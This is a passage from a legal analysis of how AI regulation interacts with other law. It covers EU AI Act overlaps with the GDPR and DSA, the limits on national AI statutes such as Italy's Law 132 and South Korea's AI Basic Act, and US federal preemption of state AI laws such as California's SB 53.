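For example, an employer who leases a car might ask the manufacturer for the car's location history, which shows where the employee who drives it has been. If the employer has no legal basis for seeing this data, the Data Act's right of access conflicts with the GDPR's restriction even in the narrow sense of *Wind Tre*, and the manufacturer must refuse.

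The rule is clear and easy to apply, and it suits a law about handing over data, but it would have worked poorly for bias testing. If the AI Act had given the GDPR priority, the company with the hiring software would have known which law to follow, but its software might have kept ranking Roma applicants unfairly without anyone being able to prove it. Article 4a was harder to draft because the legislature had to decide how far to limit each aim for the sake of the other.

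### *Russmedia* and the strength of an exclusion

The CJEU applied a clause of this kind in December 2025. An unidentified user had placed an advertisement on an online marketplace run by the Romanian company Russmedia. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of being told, but other websites had already copied it.

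The woman sued, and Russmedia relied on hosting immunity. The Court ruled against the company, and *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) explains the Court's reasoning. Russmedia was a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how personal data is processed, and it shared that role with the advertiser. Its terms of use allowed it to copy, modify and pass on advertisements for its own purposes, and it let people advertise anonymously. As a controller, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and checked that publishing them was lawful. It also needed safeguards against copying by other sites.

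Immunity did not excuse these failures, because the e-Commerce Directive, the 2000 law that then contained it, does not apply to questions covered by data protection law. Under one of the directive's recitals, quoted in the CJEU's *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (2025), the data protection directives alone govern the protection of individuals in this area. This exclusion is stronger than a savings clause because it takes data protection out of the directive's scope.

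The DSA has since replaced those immunity rules, and its wording is weaker. It is only "without prejudice" to the GDPR, and Woods finds it unclear whether the change would lead the Court to a different result. The doubt is greater because Article 2(4) of the GDPR is also without prejudice to the immunity rules. Since each clause preserves the other set of rules, neither settles whether a marketplace is liable. Articles 2(5) and 2(7) of the AI Act don't settle this either, because they preserve both laws.

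The Court will probably decide the same way under the DSA, because the GDPR's clause was already in place when the Court decided *Russmedia* and did not protect the company. But a platform can reasonably argue that the legislature excluded data protection from the earlier immunity rules and chose not to repeat that exclusion in the DSA.

Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) criticises the judgment because the Court held that a platform could be liable even though it had followed the notice-and-takedown rules. Woods also questions how the judgment fits with the EU ban on general monitoring, under which nobody may require a platform to watch everything its users post. The Court stated that checks for sensitive data are not general monitoring but did not explain why, and it is hard to see how a platform could find the sensitive advertisements without scanning all of them.

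Woods also notes that the ruling depended partly on the sensitivity of the data, and that platforms keep their immunity for other kinds of unlawful content.

Several of these laws can apply at once to an AI service that publishes what its users make. Suppose a company runs an image generator with a public gallery, and a user posts a fake sexual image of a neighbour. Under a ban added to the AI Act in 2026, the question is whether the generator had adequate safeguards against producing such images. Under data protection law, it is whether the company should have checked the image before publishing it. The DSA may still protect the company from a defamation claim until the neighbour complains. Three separate authorities or courts may decide these issues, and their answers can differ.

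### *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* and authorities that apply each other's law

When several laws apply to one practice, an authority enforcing one of them may have to interpret another. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without the users' voluntary consent. The authority held that Facebook had abused its dominant position, partly because the practice breached the GDPR. The company objected that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had breached the GDPR.

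In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU allowed a competition authority to find a breach of the GDPR where this is necessary to establish an abuse. The Court derived a procedure for this from the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, as no savings clause settled the point. The competition authority must first check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it is in doubt, it must consult the data protection authority, and it may continue by itself if it gets no objection or no reply within a reasonable time.

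An authority enforcing the AI Act can easily find itself in much the same position as the Bundeskartellamt. The provider of a high-risk system must sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements and, if it processes personal data, complies with data protection law. By the Court's reasoning, an authority that doubts the declaration could examine GDPR compliance for the purposes of the AI Act but would have to consult the data protection authority first.

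The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) applies this approach to online platforms. Under the guidelines, which the Board finalised in September 2026, an authority enforcing one law should consult its counterpart when it has to judge whether a company complies with the other.

Cooperation is harder than the court assumed, because authorities do not always have the legal power to share information. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reports that data protection authorities meeting in Dublin in July called for an EU legal basis for exchanging information with other regulators. The EDPB wrote to the Commission about the missing legal basis three weeks before it published its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements* on 2 December. The template gives authorities a model for agreeing how to cooperate, but such an agreement can't give them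 legal powers they lack.

### Who enforces

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of these models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most AI *systems*, the products that companies build on models.

Besides its exclusive competence over systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission now supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, under the amended Article 75. It already enforces the DSA's strictest duties against these services, so it can now examine a platform's recommendation algorithm under both laws.

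National authorities keep not only Annex I products but also certain other areas, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

The dividing line can look arbitrary to users. If a frontier developer offers its own tutoring assistant, the Commission supervises it, but a national authority supervises a nearly identical assistant that a small company builds on the same model, and it may interpret the Act differently. The change still makes sense for the developer's own assistant, because a fault could lie in the model or in the product around it, and one supervisor can examine both.

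Article 75 does not change the other laws. Data protection authorities still enforce the GDPR, usually led by the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Consumer authorities enforce consumer law, and copyright holders sue in national courts. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about safety incidents. On 4 December, the Irish Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models. A large developer should expect inquiries from both the European Commission and data protection authorities in the same month.

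### Double punishment

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). It also covers administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal penalties. The offence is the same if the facts are the same, even if two laws describe them differently and protect different interests.

A strict reading would make parallel enforcement nearly impossible. The CJEU dealt with this problem in *bpost* (2022). Belgium's postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in 2011 over its discount system, and the competition authority fined it about €37 million in 2012 over the same system. A court annulled the regulator's fine in 2016. The CJEU accepted that two sets of proceedings on the same facts can be lawful if they pursue different, complementary aims. Clear and precise rules must also make the duplication foreseeable,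 the two authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence.

Suppose intruders exploit weak security at a frontier developer and steal both the model's weights and its users' conversations. The Commission might fine the developer for failing to secure the model, and a data protection authority might fine it for failing to secure the conversations. The developer would argue that both fines punish the same security failure. Under *bpost*, both fines could stand because the two laws protect different interests, but only if the authorities had coordinated. Without a legal basis for sharing information, they would have trouble showing that they had, and one of them could lose its fine.

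The AI Act only partly addresses repeated fines for the same conduct. Article 99 requires an authority that fines the provider or user of a system to take into account fines that other authorities have imposed for that conduct, including under other laws. Article 101, which covers fines on providers of general-purpose models, has no such requirement. It refers to proportionality in general, so a model provider would have to rely on that and on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

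### Is parallel protection worth the trouble?

German law professor Philipp Hacker examined these overlaps in *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations*, a 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. He found duplication and inconsistency between the AI Act and the DSA, the GDPR and several sectoral laws. He recommended guidance and coordinated risk assessments in the short term, and closer alignment of the laws later. Bitkom goes further, calling for specific precedence rules in place of savings clauses.

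The bias problem shows that Bitkom is partly right. Clauses that left both laws intact could not settle whether a company was allowed to record an applicant's ethnic origin until the legislature wrote a specific permission. The two clauses on how the DSA and the GDPR interact leave a similar gap. But these problems arise where particular provisions overlap, and they don't justify giving one law general priority over another.

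The laws also differ in purpose. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as a product-safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects a fundamental right directly. A company can train an accurate, well-documented hiring tool on data it had no right to use. If compliance with the AI Act replaced compliance with the GDPR, nobody would examine how the company got the data.

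Parallel laws also protect people better when one of them is delayed. When the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring to December 2027, people refused a loan by a computer kept their rights under the GDPR. If the Commission is late with the rules that replace the AI Act's duties for machinery, no parallel law will impose those duties in the meantime.

In a report on the consultation about the DSA guidelines, the EDPB (2026) counted 33 responses, 18 of them from companies and business associations. Respondents welcomed the confirmation that the DSA and the GDPR have equal rank and must be read compatibly. The businesses focused on practical points such as automated decisions, advertising and age checks, while public authorities asked for help avoiding conflicting enforcement. The sample is small and self-selected, but the responses suggest that better coordination would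 meet many of the objections.

### The joint guidance that has yet to appear

The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. In late 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, expected them early in 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026, an EU official promised that the work would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia expected a draft soon and perhaps a final version by the end of the year. The amendments entered into force in July, but at the start of December the two bodies did not appear to have published a draft.

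Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with examples. They may let an organisation combine two assessments in one document: the GDPR's assessment of risks to personal data and the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights. This would reduce paperwork without removing either duty. Pažereckaitė said an organisation that needs the AI Act assessment will most likely need the GDPR one too, but not always the reverse. Guidelines can't bind the courts, so they could not settle whether hosting immunity protects against a GDPR claim.

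The GDPR may change before companies have used the guidance much. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, was still going through the legislative process in late October, according to Fazlioglu. It would let developers rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI, with stronger safeguards and an unconditional right for people to opt out, according to *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia. A new exception would also let developers process sensitive data that remains in their datasets, under specific conditions. Article 2(7) of the AI Act would then preserve a GDPR that restricts developers less, without any amendment to the AI Act.

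## What may national AI statutes add, and how do they rank themselves?

An EU member state can pass its own AI statute, but on most matters within the AI Act's scope, it may neither relax the Act's requirements nor add to them. Countries outside the EU have no such limit, and each decides how its AI statute ranks against its other laws and its treaties.

### Why the AI Act is largely a ceiling

The EU based most of the AI Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws so that the single market can function. A company that meets one set of rules should then be able to sell its product in all twenty-seven member states. According to recital 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), some states were already considering their own AI rules, and differences between them could fragment the market.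 The Act therefore prevents member states, according to recital 1, from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

A recital cannot by itself ban national additions, and Article 1 refers only to "harmonised rules". The limit on such additions is therefore strongest where the Act's articles are detailed. For example, the Act sets full requirements for high-risk hiring software, so a member state can hardly make the developer pass an extra national test before selling it.

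It is less clear whether states may regulate AI that the Act barely regulates, such as a drafting assistant in a notary's office. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, rejects the argument that a state may regulate what the EU has left alone. In her view, the Act covers every use of AI that it does not expressly exclude, so the lack of a specific rule for notaries does not leave states free to write one. She also cites another scholar's view that the Act leaves states too much discretion to count as full harmonisation in the strict sense. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* treats the Act as maximum harmonisation without qualification.

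Recital 9 leaves intact national laws that limit the use of AI if they fall outside the Act's scope or pursue legitimate aims other than the Act's own. Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors, insofar as those laws "are not specific to AI systems". Since the Act's own aims include health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, a state will struggle to find a different aim. A general law that also covers AI is thus much safer than an AI statute. For example, a ban on advertising gambling to children can apply to a chatbot, but a state needs another justification to ban children from using chatbots.

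### The openings

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves national security to the member states. The Act does not limit how strictly or loosely a state regulates AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 2(11) makes the Act only a minimum standard for employers' use of AI. States may keep or introduce rules on such use that are "more favourable to workers", and may allow collective agreements that go further. A state could, for example, require a works council's consent before a warehouse starts using AI to monitor its staff. The clause would much less clearly support a duty on the software's developer, because it refers to use by employers.

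Article 5 of the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims. Even for those purposes, police may use it only if their country has passed a law allowing it, so the ban stays in place if a state does nothing. States may allow it for some of the purposes or for none, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 37* shows. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, they may also pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, and must notify the Commission of their rules on live use within 30 days of adopting them.

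Article 114 lets a state ask the Commission for approval to keep an existing stricter rule on grounds such as public policy, health or the environment. To introduce a new one, the state must show new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that country. A government worried about what frontier models might do to elections or cybersecurity could not easily meet the test for a new rule.

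Liability may give member states more room for their own rules than any of these. The EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that national law still governs negligence claims. Even if a member state cannot order a developer to test its model more thoroughly, it may therefore be able to let victims sue over inadequate testing.

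### How to challenge a national rule

Suppose France wanted to require companies to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model there. The AI Act sets its own duties for such models and requires no licence, and none of its clauses allowing national rules covers the French requirement.

The Commission can object to a national technical rule before it becomes law. A 2015 directive requires states to notify the Commission of draft technical rules on products and online services, then wait three months before adopting them. If the Commission sees a conflict with EU law, it sends a detailed opinion, which extends the wait. If a state doesn't notify the Commission, national courts must refuse to apply the rule against a company, as the CJEU held in *CIA Security* (1996).

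If France adopted the licence anyway, the Commission could bring infringement proceedings, though it wouldn't have to and a developer couldn't force it to. But a developer fined for having no licence could ask a French court to set the rule aside, and the court could refer the question to the CJEU. A developer providing its service from Ireland could also invoke the e-Commerce Directive, which generally bars a state from imposing general obligations on online services established in another member state, as the CJEU confirmed in *Google Ireland* (2023).

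Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, points out that civil servants apply a new law long before a judge reviews it. Civil servants cannot refer questions to the CJEU, and she expects them to follow the national text because it is easier to access. A company may therefore have to either leave the market or comply for years with a rule that turns out to be invalid.

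Even copying the AI Act into national law can be unlawful. Since *Variola* (1973), the CJEU has not allowed states to reproduce a directly applicable regulation in a way that hides its EU origin. A company reading only the national copy might not realise that the CJEU has final authority over its interpretation.

### Italy's Law 132

Italy was the first to test these limits. Its Senate gave final approval to an AI law on 17 September 2025, by 77 votes to 55, according to *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm. The text published in the official journal, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), has 28 articles, compared with 113 in the AI Act.

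Law 132 repeatedly defers to the AI Act. Article 1(2) requires courts and authorities to interpret and apply the law in conformity with the Act. The government's draft referred only to EU law in general until a parliamentary amendment made the reference specific to the Act (*Principi e finalità della legge italiana*). Article 2 takes its definitions of AI systems and models from the Act. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the Act.

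These clauses do not fit the usual types neatly. Article 1(2) requires judges to choose the reading of Italian law that agrees with the AI Act, but it does not disapply any Italian rule. If no reading agrees, EU law prevails because it has primacy. Article 3(5) is a ceiling that Italy has imposed on itself. A company facing a stricter Italian duty can rely on Article 3(5) without first proving a breach of EU law.

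But other articles of the same law seem to create obligations. Patients have a right to know when AI is used in their care. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals must tell clients which AI systems they use, and may use AI only for supporting tasks. Employers must inform workers about AI. Children under fourteen need parental consent to access AI technologies.

This can be reconciled with Article 3(5) if that article covers only duties attached to the systems and models themselves, such as testing and documentation. A lawyer's duty to a client would then fall outside it, as a rule about the legal profession. This reading is plausible, and without it much of the law would have little effect. But it resolves the conflict only within Italian law. Under EU law, each addition still needs either an opening in EU legislation or a separate aim.

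The duty to inform workers fits Article 2(11). The new crime of spreading harmful deepfakes without the victim's consent, punishable by one to five years in prison, is also fairly easy to defend, since it punishes a person for injuring another rather than regulating the product. The duties towards patients and clients are harder to defend, because these people are not "workers" and the duties apply to AI that the Act does not classify as high-risk.

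The rule on children is doubtful for a different reason. Recital 9 protects national laws on minors only if they are not specific to AI, and this rule is specific to AI. The GDPR lets states set the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data, from thirteen to sixteen, so Italy can defend the part of the rule that concerns data. It can less easily defend requiring a separate consent for *access* to AI.

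### Did the Commission object?

Italy notified the draft on 2 August 2024, and the Commission objected in a detailed opinion in early November. Accounts of the opinion differ. Burelli, relying on a parliamentary record, lists two objections, one to an article requiring broadcasters to mark AI-generated content with the letters "IA" at the beginning and end, and one to a preference in public procurement for suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres. Hogan Lovells describes a much longer list, including the definition of AI models, the information owed to patients, the limits on professionals, the penalties and the independence of the supervisory authorities. The longer list is probably right, because Hogan Lovells and ADVANT Nctm both cite the opinion by its number.

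The opinion led to several changes. The Senate deleted the labelling article, which overlapped with Article 50 of the AI Act, and replaced the draft's definition of AI models with a reference to the Act's. It also dropped a duty to explain to patients the benefits of the technology and the logic behind its decisions. The draft had allowed AI in court work only for organisation and research. The final text instead reserves every decision on law, facts and evidence to the judge.

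Other changes were slight. Public bodies "may" now favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy, whereas the draft required them to do so for "critical" data. Agrati still considers this a preference based on nationality that is incompatible with the single market. She seems right, since a supplier with a data centre in Lyon would still lose a tender if the ministry used the option. The supervisory authorities are still two government agencies. ADVANT Nctm concludes that Italy fixed the definitions but did not address the Commission's concerns about excessive duties and independence. That is too harsh on the duties, which the Senate did soften.

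Agrati did not think the amendments had removed the risk of infringement proceedings. Burelli doubted the law was needed at all and suspected its purpose was mainly political.

### What the Italian law means for a frontier developer

The Italian law affects foreign frontier developers mainly through the rules it adds to other areas of law, rather than through its principles. A developer offering a chatbot in Italy may need to verify age and parental consent, and one selling to Italian ministries may need to store data locally. If Italian copyright law covers the copying, a developer that trains on works whose owners have reserved their rights may commit a criminal offence under Article 26 as well as infringe copyright.

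The law also gave the government twelve months to write further rules. Article 16 allows a decree on training data but forbids obligations beyond the AI Act in areas the Act covers. Article 24 authorises rules on unlawful uses of AI without that limit. It calls for a new offence of failing to adopt security measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems, if the failure endangers life, public safety or the state. It also calls for rules to help victims prove their claims. A prosecutor might therefore expect more of a developer than the AI Office does, and the developer would answer that the Act already sets the standard for model security. ADVANT Nctm lists two decrees from 2026, one on authorities, penalties and sandboxes, and one that opens the way to direct claims against insurers for harm caused by AI.

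A gap could arise in national security. The AI Act excludes this area, and Article 6 of the Italian law also excludes it for the intelligence services, the armed forces and certain police work. These activities must still respect fundamental rights and the constitution. For the intelligence services and companies working exclusively for national security, a government regulation is supposed to set out how the law's principles apply. Until the government adopts it, a developer supplying a model to an Italian intelligence agency must follow constitutional principles but has few concrete duties under either AI law.

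Italy's AI statute fills a temporary gap in the rules for courts. The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI that helps judges do not start until December 2027. Until the Act is fully implemented, Article 15(3) of the Italian statute requires the Ministry of Justice to authorise the testing and use of AI in ordinary courts. It is unsettled whether a state may generally adopt stopgap rules while the EU's duties are postponed. A rule that expires when those duties begin should be easier to defend than a permanent one, because it does little to obstruct them.

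### South Korea's residual clause

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a residual clause. Under Article 5, the Act governs AI matters unless another statute specifically provides otherwise. The same article requires future AI legislation to conform to the Act's purpose, but this is mostly a political commitment, because an ordinary statute cannot bind parliament when it passes a later one.

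The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents. Sectoral statutes are unlikely to provide specifically for these duties, so the residual clause should rarely help a frontier developer avoid them. The clause matters more to the developer's customers, such as hospitals and banks.

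It is unclear how much another law must cover before the AI Basic Act gives way. If a statute on digital medical products regulates an AI tool's clinical safety but does not require the hospital to tell patients about the AI, the sensible reading is that the AI Basic Act still governs the notice. However, a company could argue that the medical statute covers the whole product. The risk of a gap is greater because South Korea's data protection statute also has a residual clause. Both laws address explanations of automated decisions and, read literally, each could defer to the other. A court can avoid this by applying data protection law to decisions about personal data and the AI Basic Act to duties about the system, but neither clause makes that distinction.

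The AI Basic Act also contains an equivalence clause for high-impact AI, its category for uses such as health care and lending. A company that has taken comparable measures under another law, as specified by decree, counts as having complied. This is safer than the residual clause because the company must have taken the measures, whereas the existence of another statute may be enough under the residual clause.

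### Treaties in South Korea and Vietnam

Under South Korea's constitution, treaties have the same effect as domestic statutes, so a conflict between the AI Basic Act and a trade agreement falls under the maxims that later rules override earlier ones and specific rules override general ones. In Vietnam, whose AI law took effect in March 2026, a 2016 statute gives treaties precedence over domestic legislation other than the constitution. When two statutes of Vietnam's National Assembly conflict, the later one normally prevails, so a future health or banking law could displace a stricter rule in the AI law even if nobody intended it to.

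Giving treaties priority can favour some foreign developers over others. Vietnam belongs to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that generally forbids members to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale if a company from another member country owns the software. If a Vietnamese regulator demanded the source code of such an AI product, a Japanese developer could invoke the treaty. Because the United States is not a member, an American developer could do so only if a subsidiary in a member country, such as Japan or Singapore, owned the software.

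## When does US federal law displace state AI law?

Congress has not passed a statute that displaces state AI laws as a group, so a company must follow the AI rules of each state where it does business, unless a particular federal law overrides one of them. For example, California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks from the most capable models, has applied since January 2026. Several drafts in Congress would displace more state law. How much more depends on a few words in each draft and on how courts read them.

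### Express, field and conflict preemption

Under express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. Courts start with the statute's wording. Since *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), they have not presumed that Congress meant to spare state law when it wrote a preemption clause, so drafters who want doubts resolved in the states' favour have to say so in the bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has asked for this. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes the company as wanting preemption "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

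Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that states cannot add their own rules, even ones that agree with it. Nuclear safety is such a field, but in 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983) because it accepted that California was worried about the plants' cost rather than their safety. So a state can sometimes regulate the same object for a different reason. If Congress occupied the field of catastrophic AI risk, states might still be able to regulate the same models to protect consumers or workers.

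Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, believes that a Senate bill called the Future of AI Innovation Act would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. The bill would have a federal centre help agencies develop "voluntary best practices". That is probably not enough to occupy the field, because voluntary practices leave plenty of room for mandatory state rules.

Under conflict preemption, federal law displaces a state law even without an express preemption clause if obeying both laws is impossible or if the state law obstructs Congress's aims. The outcome of the obstacle test is hard to predict because a judge first has to decide what Congress, or the agency it empowered, was trying to do.

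### Why a savings clause may not save a state law

Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord when she hit a tree and was badly injured. The car had seat belts but no airbag. She sued Honda, arguing that it was negligent under District of Columbia law not to install one. The federal car-safety statute seemed to protect her claim, because it had a savings clause under which complying with a federal safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law (law that judges develop through cases).

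The plaintiff lost in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), by five votes to four. The savings clause kept her claim outside the statute's express preemption clause but did not prevent conflict preemption. The Department of Transportation had deliberately required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some cars of the 1987 model year. It wanted manufacturers to try several devices, and it feared a public backlash if it required airbags in every car at once. A jury verdict that all such cars needed airbags would have defeated that plan.

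*Geier* has limits. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal standard let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain rear seats. A family sued over a death in a seat with only a lap belt, and the Court allowed the claim because keeping that choice open was not an important aim of the rule. The department had permitted the choice mainly because shoulder belts for those seats cost more. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not stop a state from holding a manufacturer liable for leaving them off.

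Suppose a federal agency lets AI developers choose among several ways of protecting a model's weights from theft. If the agency wants to find out which works best, a developer could cite *Geier* to challenge a state court's finding that its choice was negligent. If the agency only wants to keep costs down, *Williamson* would support the victim's claim. The agency's reasons for a rule can therefore determine whether state liability survives, even under the same savings clause.

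### How far the trigger words reach

How far a preemption clause reaches depends largely on the verb or phrase that defines which state laws it displaces. "Relating to" is among the broadest. The federal statute that deregulated airlines bars state laws "relating to" fares, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this stopped states from using their ordinary consumer laws against misleading fare advertisements, even though those laws did not mention airlines. A clause that displaced state laws "relating to AI models" could likewise stop states from applying their ordinary fraud laws to AI models.

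The phrase "expressly regulates" is much narrower. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on junk e-mail, displaces state laws that expressly regulate commercial e-mail, except laws against deception. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes this as a test of what the state law covers on its face. A general state law against breaking into computers survives even if a prosecutor uses it against someone who sends junk e-mail.

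The leading federal draft on AI uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption statute, according to Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. He places it between the other two and expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it claims to regulate.

He bases this partly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court ruled against California's slaughterhouse rules. California had barred slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk and from selling their meat. Because the federal ceiling covers slaughterhouse operations, the state argued that the sales ban regulated sales rather than operations. The Court replied that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and that any state could otherwise evade the federal clause by banning the sale of meat from any process it disliked.

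A state sales ban can survive when no federal statute bars stricter state rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although nearly all the farms were in other states. No federal statute barred stricter state rules on how farmers house pigs, and the Court rejected the industry's argument that the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce was enough to defeat the law. AI companies making that argument against state AI laws face the same difficulty.

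### What SB 53 and the other state laws provide

State laws on frontier models contain their own precedence rules. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents, and it requires large frontier developers to also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. These duties are cumulative, so they add to duties under other laws and leave existing remedies in place. A developer that fully complies with SB 53 can still face a negligence claim from someone its model has harmed.

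SB 53 also has an equivalence clause for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that addresses catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. As long as the developer meets that standard, it complies with California's reporting rules, even if the standard requires no report to California. If the developer falls short, it violates SB 53.

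Voluntary federal guidance binds nobody by itself, but if a developer elects to follow it under SB 53, California can enforce it as a duty. The clause also sets a test of equivalence for the office to apply, and the office must withdraw a designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The clause covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to give California its framework and its reports on new models.

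SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. If a defence contract forbids a developer to disclose an incident on a classified system, the developer does not have to report that incident but must still meet its other duties under SB 53. The word "strictly" suggests a narrow reading, so a contract that merely makes reporting inconvenient should not count. A developer could still try to negotiate secrecy terms to avoid reporting, but the federal agency would have to agree.

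Cities and counties have less freedom to regulate AI than states do. California wants Congress not to override its rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but SB 53 displaces local rules specifically on that subject if they were adopted since the start of 2025. San Francisco can't impose its own safety framework requirement on the frontier developers based there, but it can still limit how its police use AI.

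New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, likewise imposed its duties in addition to those under other laws. It also applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which in practice excludes few commercial models. New York has since brought the Act much closer to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Bullock notes that it gives no state agency explicit power to write rules. Without further legislation, Illinois would find it hard to run a system like California's, which depends on an agency designating federal standards by regulation.

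None of these clauses could prevent Congress from preempting the laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, but the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without this provision. The equivalence clause matters when Congress instead creates a federal reporting duty and leaves state law in force.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt to displace state AI laws came in 2025, in the budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. As Hung (2026) quotes it, the original text barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". That would have blocked state laws on chatbots, hiring tools and frontier models without setting a federal standard to replace them.

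The clause pausing state AI laws changed several times. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a version aimed at laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, with an exception for laws that facilitate it, and a compromise that shortened the pause to five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Supporters later tried and failed to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill.

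In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. An executive order can tell federal agencies what to do, but it can't displace state law unless a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The order therefore told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Department of Commerce to list "onerous" state laws and announce that states with such laws could not receive certain broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain which state laws are displaced by its powers over deceptive conduct.

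By late June 2026, according to Jung, only the Department of Justice had met its deadline, creating its task force in January. The Federal Communications Commission could not start because it was waiting for the list from Commerce. Even a finished policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission would have carried limited weight, because such statements explain an agency's view of the law but lack the force of a regulation.

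The task force had one quick success. On 9 April, the AI company X.AI sued Colorado over its AI Act, which targeted discrimination by automated systems. The Department of Justice joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement completely. Colorado then replaced the Act with a lighter law, SB 189. Jung counts this as a win for the department. It was a political win, but because the state gave way so early, the case is weak support for the idea that existing federal law displaces state AI laws. Jung adds that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department would find it harder to sue without a private company as plaintiff.

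In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would preserve general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, and would leave states in control of zoning and their own use of AI. It would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

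### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

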